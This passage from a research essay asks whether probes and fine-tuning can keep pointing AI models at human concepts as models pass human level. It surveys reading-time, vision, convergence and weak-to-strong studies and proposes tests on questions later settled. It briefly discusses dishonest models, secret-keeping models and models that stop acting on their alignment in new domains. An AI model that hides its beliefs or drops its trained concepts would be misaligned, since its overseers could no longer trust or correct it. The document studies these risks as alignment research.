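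In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the reverse among larger models. They tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and 10 people whose eye movements were recorded as they read newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best on both datasets, and the fit got worse as model size increased.

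The earlier studies had used much smaller models, so Oh and Schuler suspected that small and large models followed different trends. Later work found both trends within a single set of models. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, describe an experiment that followed the Pythia models through training. The models' fit to reading times improved for the first 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and then declined. The decline began less than 1% of the way through the 300-billion-token training run.

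### Why better predictions fit readers worse

Oh and Schuler traced much of the decline to nouns and adjectives, especially names. A large model assigns very low surprisal to "Presley" after "Elvis", but people still slow down at names, possibly because names bring many associations to mind. For the kinds of word where the fit worsened most, average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest.

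Suppose a name has a surprisal of 9 bits in a small model and 6 bits in a large one, and readers spend an extra 36 milliseconds on it. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the small model predicts this exactly, while the large model predicts only 24 milliseconds. Raising the large model's rate to 6 milliseconds per bit would correct its prediction for the name. But words like "and" or "can" have about the same surprisal in both models, so the higher rate would predict too much time for them. Oh and Schuler found both kinds of error. They describe the larger models' predictions as "more and more superhuman", meaning that the models use knowledge of rare words that no reader has.

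Michaelov and Levy's alternative explanation is that reading time may depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. Readers' eyes usually move on from a word within 250 milliseconds, probably before the brain has fully worked the preceding words into the meaning of the sentence. The Pythia models fitted reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions were most like these statistics, and the fit declined as they learned more complicated patterns. If this explanation is right, the large models match a fast and shallow part of reading less well, but may still represent what readers go on to understand.

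### Leaked text, brain scans and Chinese

The large models in these studies might have memorised the test texts, many of which are available online. To test this, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, trained three new models, with 28 million to 162 million parameters, on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any passage in five reading datasets. Larger models still fitted the reading data worse on all five. Deliberately training the models on the test passages made the decline steeper, so leaked text could exaggerate the reversal, but it isn't the cause.

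Brain scans gave similar results. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, compared surprisal from 17 models with activity in the brain's language areas. Surprisal from larger models matched the brain activity significantly less well in both datasets, one from 78 people listening to stories and the other from a smaller group reading short passages. When they averaged the scans across people, the decline in the reading dataset was no longer statistically significant.

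The reversal is not universal. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on three sets of eye-tracking data. The table shows how much the models' surprisal late in training improved the fit to total reading time. The scores depend on the amount of data, so they are comparable only within a row.

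| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

As the same models grew, they became more like readers of the novel but less like readers of the encyclopedia-style passages. The novel was the only story in the study, so Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether the type of text caused the difference.

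Their results are also a problem for the explanation based on simple statistics, because moving away from those statistics is evidently not enough to make a model less like readers. In the largest model, surprisal moved away from three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports, but its fit to total reading time fell from its peak by only 3% on the novel, compared with 24% on the news reports.

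### Likeness and readability

Most of these studies measure whether a model's outputs, or the reasons for them, resemble a person's. Pointing a model at a human concept requires only that a probe or light fine-tuning can extract that concept from the model. A model can predict the word "Presley" better than any reader and still represent that the word is a name, that it is rare, or even that people would slow down when reading it.

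Reading research offers some direct evidence that a model can keep such information. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from the earlier layers of 21 open models by applying each model's final output step directly to a layer's activations, skipping the later layers. Surprisal from the internal layers of larger models fitted human data at least as well as surprisal from smaller models. For people reading stories one word at a time, layers in the first fifth of the network improved the fit more than three times as much as layers in the last fifth.

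The best layer depends on the task. In one task, people chose which of two words continued the same stories, which takes longer than ordinary reading. The last fifth of the layers fitted the data from this task far better than the first fifth. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes later work in which deeper layers also better captured the difficulty of sentences with awkward grammar.

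Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, note a weakness in this evidence. Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data, which could favour large models because they have more layers to pick from. Riccio and Maturo used new data for their own test and controlled for the best single layer. Among equally surprising words, people took longer over those whose surprisal kept changing until late in the network, so the course of the computation holds some information about readers that the final prediction lacks. But the improvement was small and varied between datasets, and the average was not significantly above zero when they treated the datasets as a sample of possible datasets.

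The best evidence that readability can fall comes from vision. Researchers predicted the activity of each of a monkey's neurons by fitting a weighted sum of a network's activations, much as they would train a linear probe. The predictions were worse for more accurate networks, even using each network's best layer. This shows that something biological vision computes can become harder to read from a network as the network gets better at the same task. However, a neuron's activity is not a human concept, and a probe for "dog" would surely still work on EVA-02.

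The comparable trend in language is the opposite. Lin and Schuler cite studies in which the internal activations of larger language models predicted brain scans better, even though the models' surprisal predicted them worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because larger models also have more activations to fit to the scans. Riccio and Maturo cite work by Lin and colleagues in which untrained networks of the same size achieved much of the same fit.

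A fairly simple adjustment can sometimes recover human-like structure. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a method by Muttenthaler and colleagues that applies a linear transformation to a vision model's representations, bringing them closer to people's judgements of which pictures are similar without making the model worse at other tasks. Unlike the harmonizer, this method only rearranges what the model already represents, so it is a better analogy for pointing a model at human concepts.

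Similarity to people is not always desirable either. A human simulator would match people perfectly, including their mistakes, and a model that becomes less like people may have stopped sharing those mistakes.

The image classifiers' differences from people are more worrying, because some arise from the classifiers using the wrong evidence. Linsley and colleagues show vision transformers relying on backgrounds and watermarks. These networks were trained on human labels to recognise objects, but on many pictures a rule about backgrounds gives the same answer as a rule about the object. This is the problem of labels failing to select the intended concept, and it occurred even on photographs that anyone can check.

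### The role of the training objective

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested whether the training objective affects how human-like a network is. They trained 11 versions of an image network with the same architecture and data, changing only the balance between learning to name a picture's category and learning which pictures are likely to occur. A setting called α controlled this balance, from 0 for only naming to 1 for only learning which pictures are likely.

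On all six tests of human likeness, the best network was trained on a mixture of the two goals. The best α was about 0.3 for matching the ClickMe maps and about 0.8 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. The test of whether networks go by an object's shape or its texture is less convincing, because likeness kept rising with α and the score at α = 1 was unreliable, as that network had never learned to name categories.

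This experiment shows that the objective affects likeness to people, but it did not compare networks of different sizes, so it can't show that the objective caused the earlier reversal. The harmonizer is better evidence for that, since adding a goal to ordinary training raised both likeness and accuracy. The link to the objective is plausible in reading too, but less well tested. Next-word prediction rewards a model for every improvement on rare names, even after the model predicts them better than a human reader would.

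In both image and language models, likeness to people rose with performance for years, closely enough for researchers to fit straight lines, and then fell. This gives a developer good reason not to extrapolate from a rising curve alone. It does not show that the readability of a concept like truth will also fall. As with the concepts in chess and Hex, that may depend on whether training keeps rewarding the model for representing the concept after it surpasses people. A classifier that can recognise a picture from its background has less need to represent the object as people do.

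## Whether the trend could bend or break above human level

Some years before researchers measured the reversals in image and reading research, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah sketched a similar reversal in how easily people can understand a network's concepts. He placed it at about human level. Evan Hubinger described the sketch in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019).

### Olah's curve

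The sketch plots interpretability against the strength of a model. Interpretability starts high, because people can easily understand very simple models such as linear regression. It then dips, because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. It rises again as models become able to represent the proper concepts, and peaks near human level. Olah hypothesised that beyond that level the concepts stay clear but become alien to people, so interpretability falls.

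Hubinger thinks the final fall in interpretability only reflects the limits of a human overseer. If AI assists the overseer, interpretability might keep rising or level off.

In a later comment on the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah warned people not to take the graph too seriously, calling it a vague intuition drawn for a talk in about 2017. It came from informal impressions of image networks. A digit classifier with no layers between input and output is easy to understand, and one with a single such layer is very hard. AlexNet is easier, and the later InceptionV1 is easier still. Olah added that small networks might be confusing for other reasons, such as overfitting or representing several features with the same neurons, and that the pattern might be specific to vision. None of these observations concerned the fall beyond human level, so that part of the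 curve is conjecture.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the dip exists in language models. He observes that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image networks are very hard to interpret. The post replies that single-layer transformers may belong at the easy left-hand end of the curve, with today's large models still in the dip. Nanda's observation fits both views, and neither helps much in predicting what happens past human level.

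Even if the fall is real, it would affect whether we can point models at human concepts only if alien concepts replaced the human ones or made them harder to read. Neither has happened to the concept of king safety in AlphaZero.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that superhuman models will still have human concepts. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the machine. Wentworth expects most physical systems to have short summaries like this, which capture everything about the system that affects things far away. On this view, people's everyday concepts, such as the concept of a tree, are summaries of this kind, and many kinds of mind will learn the same ones, including superhuman models.

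Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept must be contained in another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two things, such as the exact states of two distant portions of a gas. Each of them explains the connection between the two portions with a hidden variable. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable Bob has chosen. She can be sure exactly when hers meets two conditions:

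- Mediation: given the variable, the state of one portion says nothing more about the state of the other.
- Redundancy: either portion alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature meets both conditions. The two portions have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the details of their molecules are unrelated. In the proof, Bob's variable fully explains the connection between the portions, so it must contain anything they have in common. That includes Alice's variable, because she can work it out from either portion. Without redundancy there is no guarantee, because Bob could use the full state of one portion as his variable.

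The theorem allows for small errors in these conditions, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. A superhuman model would predict some things better than people do, and the guarantee doesn't hold for those things. The theorem also guarantees only that Bob's variable determines Alice's, which doesn't help a linear probe if the relationship is complicated. Many concepts also fail the redundancy condition. For example, half of a program is rarely enough to tell whether the whole program does what its user wanted. The theorem is therefore more reassuring about concepts like temperature than about the ones alignment needs.

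### Convergence among models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. The researchers tested this on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model and measured the overlap, so two matches out of ten would score 0.2. Better language models scored higher, roughly along a straight line. The paper suggests that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general models have less room to differ. But the scores reached only 0.16, and the paper leaves open whether that is a lot.

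Part of the trend came from how similarity was measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with the width of a network even when the data are unrelated. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures to estimate the scores expected by chance. After they corrected for chance, the correlation between language ability and one measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between language ability and the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85.

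But with only 1,024 pictures, even the nearest neighbours may have little in common. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool to 15 million, and the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. A vision model and a language model seem to agree on broad categories but not on the finer distinctions within them.

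Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend could be extrapolated. They used the lines relating the 2024 models' benchmark scores to their similarity with a vision model to predict the similarity of newer language models. On each of four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average similarity. Similarity had levelled off within two years. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old lines still had some predictive value, so the trend had partly continued.

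Language models differ even from one another in their finer distinctions. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared how 16 models arrange sentences in their internal representations. The correlation between models averaged about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. This matters for a concept like truth, because a false statement can differ from a true one by a single word. The models shared some sensitivity to logic, since changing the scope of words such as "not" disturbed their agreement more than changing the syntax or who did what to whom.

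Even if models converged completely with one another, they might not converge on human concepts. Today's models may agree with one another, and with people, because people wrote the text and took the photographs they were trained on. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, and that special-purpose systems might not converge at all. If models do converge on reality, they should move away from human concepts wherever people are mistaken. That would help a probe designed to detect truth, but two superhuman models could also share a concept that no person has.

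According to *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), larger models' ratings of word meanings are closer to people's on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (how alive something is). Emotion is more closely related to what people want from an AI system than most of the other dimensions are.

### Two curves that agree up to human level

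Suppose a researcher measures how accurately a probe applies a human concept in models of increasing ability *s*, where *s* = 1 is human level. Here are two formulas for the accuracy:

steady = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e^(−2s))

bending = 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 + (s/2)⁸)

| Ability *s* | Steady | Bending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.816 |
| 1 (human level) | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| 1.5 | 0.975 | 0.932 |
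| 2 | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.519 |

Up to human level, the two probes' curves always differ by less than 0.002. But at twice human level, one probe is almost perfect and the other is wrong a quarter of the time.

A larger test would hardly help. To detect the gap at *s* = 1 with a margin of two standard errors, researchers would need about 90,000 questions, even if they knew the steady formula exactly. They would also have to estimate its constants from the data, and using 1.975 instead of 2 in the exponent lowers the steady curve at *s* = 1 by as much as the extra divisor does.

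The bending formula is invented, and nothing suggests that real models follow it. But measurements below human level are equally compatible with Olah's conjecture and with Wentworth's hypothesis. The steady formula is a reasonable first guess because it is simpler, but the straight lines that researchers fitted to reading times were also a reasonable first guess, and that trend later reversed. To choose between the curves, a researcher needs either measurements from models beyond human level or a reason to expect that the divisor is or isn't there.

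### Gradual bends and sudden breaks

The bending curve stops rising between *s* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Developers who moved ahead in small steps could notice this if they could still grade some of the answers, though they might mistake it for a harmless levelling off, like the one in AlphaZero's probe scores. A sudden break would give them no warning.

Reports of emergent abilities are one reason to expect sudden changes. An ability is emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, with little sign of it in between. Concept-pointing could fail abruptly if a model suddenly became able to predict its supervisor's mistakes, since it could then easily copy them.

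In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps may come from the metric instead of the model. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each part right 60% of the time, independently, scores 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. At 80% per part it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. The score seems to leap, although the underlying skill improved steadily. This may explain why Huh and colleagues found that, as language models grew more similar to a vision model, their common-sense scores rose in a straight line while their maths scores rose much more abruptly.

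The same arithmetic can turn a small decline into a large one. If a probe has to judge 100 parts of a program and its accuracy on each part drops from 99.9% to 99%, its chance of judging them all correctly falls from 90% to 37%. This failure matters even if the choice of metric explains it, because the user needs the whole program to work. One precaution is to track accuracy on the parts, where the decline is gradual and people may still be able to check the answers.

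Some jumps probably do reflect changes inside the model, such as the one Yao and colleagues saw during pretraining, when students began to outperform their supervisors.

### Two phases of weak-to-strong learning

Theory also allows for a break. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study a weak classifier that learns from *n* correct labels and still does little better than guessing. This classifier then labels a larger set of examples for a strong classifier, which fits those labels exactly. As *n* grows without limit, the strong classifier approaches either perfect accuracy or the accuracy of guessing.

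The outcome depends on how many weak labels there are and how much the right answer stands out among the student's features. The student has *n*^p features. Of these, *n*^r are prominent, meaning that they vary more than the rest, and the right answer depends on one of them. Together, the prominent features account for a share *n*^(−q) of all the variation. If q′ and r′ describe the supervisor's features in the same way, the student succeeds when it has more than *n*^u weak labels, where:

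u = q′ + r′ − min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)}

For example, suppose q′ + r′ = 1.3, r = 0.8, and the student gets *n*^1.4 weak labels (about 400,000 if *n* is 10,000).

| Student's features | Share of variation in prominent features | Weak labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^2.2 | n^(−0.9) | more than n^1.5 | guessing |
| n^2.4 | n^(−0.9) | more than n^1.3 | perfect |
| n^2.4 | n^(−1) | more than n^1.5 | guessing |

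Adding features takes the student from guessing to perfect accuracy, which is consistent with the hope that scale helps. But a student of the same size does no better than guessing if its prominent features account for a smaller share of the variation. If human concepts became less prominent in stronger models, weak labels that once worked well could stop working.

Real students are unlikely to switch this cleanly. The theorem covers linear classifiers on idealised data, and the jump is sharp only in the limit. In simulations with *n* = 50, accuracy rose gradually as the number of weak labels increased. Wu and Sahai note that the right answer rarely depends on a single feature in practice, so a real transition would be between intermediate levels of accuracy. Under different assumptions, they expect, but have not proved, a further phase in which the student imitates its supervisor. Such imitation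 is closer to the human simulator than random guessing is.

### Capabilities and alignment

The trend could also break in what a model does with its concepts. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares (2022) expects AI systems at some point to start working very well in domains far beyond their training, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". He predicts that their alignment will not carry over to those domains. A model might then understand better than ever whether a program does what its user wanted, but no longer act on that concept as it was trained to.

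*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* gives one reason for expecting intelligence to generalise better than alignment. Training favours simple solutions, which helps a model that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere, but the post argues that this helps less with acting on human values. Models also often get feedback on wrong predictions in a new domain, because events contradict those predictions. A model that has learned to pursue people's approval instead of their interests gets no comparable feedback.

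Others argue that alignment generalises further than capabilities. A model that is robustly motivated to be helpful can apply that motivation wherever it understands what would help, without learning it again for each domain. This seems right if the model has that motivation, but training may instead have produced a different one that led to the same behaviour on every training example. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise the AI, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

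The experimental evidence is limited. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved AI. The training affected behaviour in tests that resembled those documents, but the effect faded in more realistic chat and agent tests. Documents about misaligned AI led to similar scores on the realistic tests, so this kind of training may generalize poorly whatever its content. The experiment used only one model and didn't compare alignment with capabilities.

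Soares's argument applies more to concept-pointing by fine-tuning than by probing. Fine-tuning relies on the model to use the concept in its answers, which is the step Soares expects to fail. A probe only has to read the concept, so it could keep working in a model that had stopped acting on that concept.

### Changes in how models are built

A trend measured on pretrained models describes what happens as models get better at predicting human text. Representing human concepts is useful for that task. If developers improve later models by other means, the models can become more capable while representing human concepts stays only as useful as before or becomes less so.

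Training methods can matter more than size. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares 77 open models with people's judgements of how similar various objects are. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of how closely a model matched people. The match also tended to improve over successive stages of training after pretraining. So far, later training seems to have moved models closer to people, at least on everyday objects.

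Heavier reinforcement learning could have the opposite effect. When a program marks the answers, as it can in maths or coding, training rewards the model for correct results, however it reaches them. The model would keep the human concepts that help and might neglect the rest, as the Hex program did with dead cells. A graph of readability against total computing power would hide this change. If developers used ten times as much computing power and put all the extra into reinforcement learning, the new model would be far to the right on the graph, even though it had learned no more from human text than its predecessor.

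If models stopped reasoning in text, they would lose another link to human concepts. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they put at least some of their intermediate conclusions into words. A model that instead passed activations from one step to the next could use intermediate ideas that no phrase describes. Probes trained on written statements might not work on those activations. Detectors that read a model's written reasoning did well on the secret-keeping models of Cooney and colleagues, but they could not be used on a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

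New kinds of training data might also change which distinctions a model makes. Koepke and colleagues found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Beyond that length, the two kinds of model still arranged the same pictures differently. A model that learned mainly from simulations or scientific instruments could differ from a text model in the same way, and we could not tell how much from a trend measured on text models.

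Developers can partly check whether the trend still holds by running the same probe on a model before and after each new stage of training. A drop in its score on questions that people can answer would show that the old trend no longer applied. A steady score would be weaker evidence that the trend still held, because it would cover only those questions.

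## Tests on questions people could not answer

To test whether a probe works beyond human judgement, researchers need questions that nobody could answer when they built the probe but that were later answered another way. When Mallen and colleagues made their quirky models in 2023, they considered such experiments impractical because they lacked correct answers. This became much less of an obstacle in 2026, when AI systems answered several questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, and computers checked the proofs.

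### Sources of later answers

On 20 May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, reports that mathematicians with early access vouched for the argument. It also describes how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered a newer model to a complete version by 26 June in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

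Other answers came faster. Fortune (2026) reports that the proof settling the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, was already in Lean by the time Buzzard woke up. In September, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up", and Lean confirmed the result. Once a proof has been checked this way, people only have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

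Chess offers far more questions. Exhaustive tables give the result with best play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. Players long believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive position, until tables computed in the 1980s showed that the bishops usually win. A network like Maia-2, which predicts human moves, would be a good subject. Researchers could check whether a probe on it gives the true result or the one that strong players expect.

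Forecasts are another source. *Martingale Score*, a 2025 paper on how language models revise their beliefs, takes questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, partly because the real outcomes can be used as labels. But some outcomes depend on luck. If forecasters are perfectly calibrated and 95% sure of each of 200 events, about ten still won't happen, and a superhuman model might not have known which. *PROPHET* (2025) therefore argues that a forecasting benchmark should include only questions whose answers a reader could have inferred from earlier news.

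### A frozen probe

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is a useful example for designing the test. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a computer looks for values of *n* yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a survey by Kazuhisa Seto, lists randomised algorithms whose running time fell from about 1.588ⁿ in 1997 to 1.307ⁿ in 2011. The hypothesis was that the base cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved it.

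A test on statements like this would have five steps:

1. Save a strong model whose training data contains none of the answers. Train a linear probe on statements that mathematicians can judge, such as known theorems and altered versions that are false.
2. Choose the layer and threshold using other statements of the same kind, then freeze the probe.
3. Collect open statements and their negations. Ask experts how likely each is to be true, and record the model's own answer.
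4. Run the frozen probe on the open statements and publish its scores before anyone knows the answers.
5. When a proof arrives, compare the probe's verdict with the answer, the experts' guess and the model's own answer.

The same steps would work for a student model that researchers fine-tune on the labelled statements and then freeze.

A truth probe may track the model's own answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that truth probes may detect what a model believes while it is answering, which can differ from the truth. In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers froze a probe after a model's first answer and tracked its output through the rest of the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the output changed with the answer the model kept after the user replied. Belief is the right target if the model knows more than people do, but a probe that only repeats the model's stated answer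 would not help if the model were dishonest.

One control that would make the result easier to interpret is a classifier given only the wording of each statement. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers were correct at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. Wording could be a strong clue in mathematics too. If most of the test conjectures turn out to have counterexamples, a probe that rejects every sweeping claim will score well. Including the negations helps, but the test also needs conjectures that turned out to be true.

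Another control is to compare answers to the same question, so that recognising a hard question doesn't help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict a correct final answer. Across different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included each question's difficulty, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

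A random probe would also be a useful baseline. Mallen and colleagues included one because earlier work had found that some probes with random weights score well once researchers choose which end of the scale means "true".

A probe's failure would be hard to interpret if the model did not represent the answer when the reading was taken. A model that can disprove ETH after a long search may not represent that it is false when it first reads the statement. Researchers could take readings while the model works on the problem, before it writes down a conclusion, and give most weight to statements that the same model later settles. AI companies are best placed to do this because they have access to their strongest models before the proofs are public.

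### When experts were wrong

To separate truth from expert opinion, researchers need questions that experts got wrong, preferably with confidence.

ETH is one, though experts were not unanimous. Seto reproduces odds that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published in 2019. Williams gave ETH a 70% chance of being true, but only 25% to the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), a bolder claim about a more general problem. After the disproof, Williams told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he felt vindicated as a prominent sceptic, although his published odds had favoured ETH. Ramamohan Paturi, one of the two people who proposed ETH, was surprised.

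Experts' odds can also differ widely. Williams gave a 20% chance that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The blog Computational Complexity (2018) called this estimate nearly 20 points too high. Asking several experts in advance would stop researchers from later choosing whichever opinion suits their conclusion.

If a test set contained only questions that experts got wrong, a probe that always contradicted the experts would score 100%. Researchers should therefore keep the questions that experts got right, on which such a probe would score zero. This matters especially for forecasts, where selecting only the events that surprised forecasters would reward a contrarian probe for luck. The fair comparison covers every question on which the probe and the forecasters differ.

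Old mistakes are much easier to collect than new ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* includes falsehoods that people of past eras believed. A probe for what people of an era believed was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe, so the model represented the two properties largely separately. But modern text corrects many of these falsehoods, as it does the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so a harder test would use a model trained only on text written before the corrections.

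### How much a success should count

Suppose researchers think it equally likely that their probe tracks the model's belief or human opinion. They test it on a question that most experts got wrong, and count it as a success if the probe gives the right answer. If the probe tracks the model's belief, the chance of success is 0.9, since the model may be mistaken. If it tracks human opinion, the chance is 0.3, since some people had the right answer and the probe is imperfect. By Bayes' rule:

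new odds = old odds × (0.9 / 0.3) = 1 × 3 = 3

After one success, the odds are 3 to 1 that the probe tracks the model's belief, a probability of 75%. A failure instead would shift the odds more, to 1 to 7, or 12.5%, because the chance of failure is 0.1 if the probe tracks the model's belief and 0.7 if it doesn't. On a question that experts got right, both kinds of probe might have a 0.9 chance of success, so the result would not change the odds.

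Successes on similar questions add much less evidence than successes on independent ones, which would raise the odds to 9 to 1 after the second and 27 to 1 after the third. Disproving ETH also disproves SETH, so a probe that labeled ETH false for a bad reason would probably label SETH false for the same reason. Suppose that, after the first success, the chance of a second is 0.95 if the probe tracks the model's belief and 0.8 if it tracks human opinion. The second success raises the odds only from 3 to 1 to about 3.6 to 1.

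A fairly small test could distinguish a probe that tracks the model's belief from one that tracks human opinion, if its questions were independent. On 20 questions that experts got wrong, the belief probe should get about 18 right and the opinion probe about 6. The opinion probe would get 12 or more right only about 0.5% of the time. Finding 20 such questions from unrelated fields, all within the model's ability, would be harder. The calculation also compares only two explanations. The controls matter because a probe that tends to reject sweeping claims could be mistaken for one that tracks the model's belief.

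### Easy-to-hard experiments

Researchers have tested how well training on easy questions carries over to hard ones with known answers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that easy data recovered 70–100% of the gap between an unsupervised baseline and training on hard data. The comparisons ranged up to training on third-grade questions and testing on college-level ones. According to the paper, the share recovered may fall if the difference in difficulty is large enough, the models could have memorised some hard answers, and the result may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

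Models may generalize from easy problems to hard ones better when judging answers than when producing them. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) trains reward models on easy problems and uses them to supervise another model on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, cites this work as finding that reward models can generalize to harder problems even where fine-tuned language models may not.

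Kordi and colleagues' own experiments gave a less hopeful result. They estimated how hard each question is from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 4. Researchers divided each of six benchmarks into ten groups from easiest to hardest, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. The training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half. Across the benchmarks, when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large enough, training could leave a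 model worse than before.

The pattern was similar in all seven models, which had from 1 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models gave more correct answers, but their training didn't carry over to a wider range of difficulty. This is some evidence against the hope that scale alone will make training on human labels generalize further. The evidence applies more directly to fine-tuned students than to probes, since training a probe can't damage the model's existing knowledge.

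The experiments also show that different questions are hard for people and for models. Among the human measures of difficulty that Kordi and colleagues tried, answer length on one set of maths problems matched their difficulty scores best, with a correlation of 0.56. Most of the other correlations were weak, and some were negative. A question too hard for people to label may therefore be easy for a model, so the step to it from the labelled training questions could be smaller than it looks.

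The training method and the form of the question also matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on the simpler instances of a set of tasks. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the harder instances, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. But the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedures were presented in a different form. Open research questions may differ from people's labelled examples in form as well as difficulty.

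Probe performance can vary widely by subject, which an average doesn't show. Mallen and colleagues' best method recovered 75% of the gap overall on hard questions where the model gave wrong answers, but only 40% on science questions.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could tell who wrote a blog post, which is closer to a superhuman task. Their human annotators labelled 48 training examples and got 53.8% right. Prompting a model with these labels failed to bring out its full ability. Labels barely better than guessing seem too poor to point a model at a concept. Most concept-pointing proposals would use labels from cases that people judge well, so this result is a warning about working close to the limit of human judgement.

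### Predicting larger models in advance

The other test checks whether the trend continues. Researchers measure a probe on several smaller models, fit a curve, publish a predicted range for a larger model, and only then measure the probe on that model. Suppose the probe's error rate on a set of hard questions falls by 15% with each doubling in model size, reaching 21% at 16 billion parameters. The predicted error rate after two more doublings, at 64 billion, would be 21% × 0.85² ≈ 15%.

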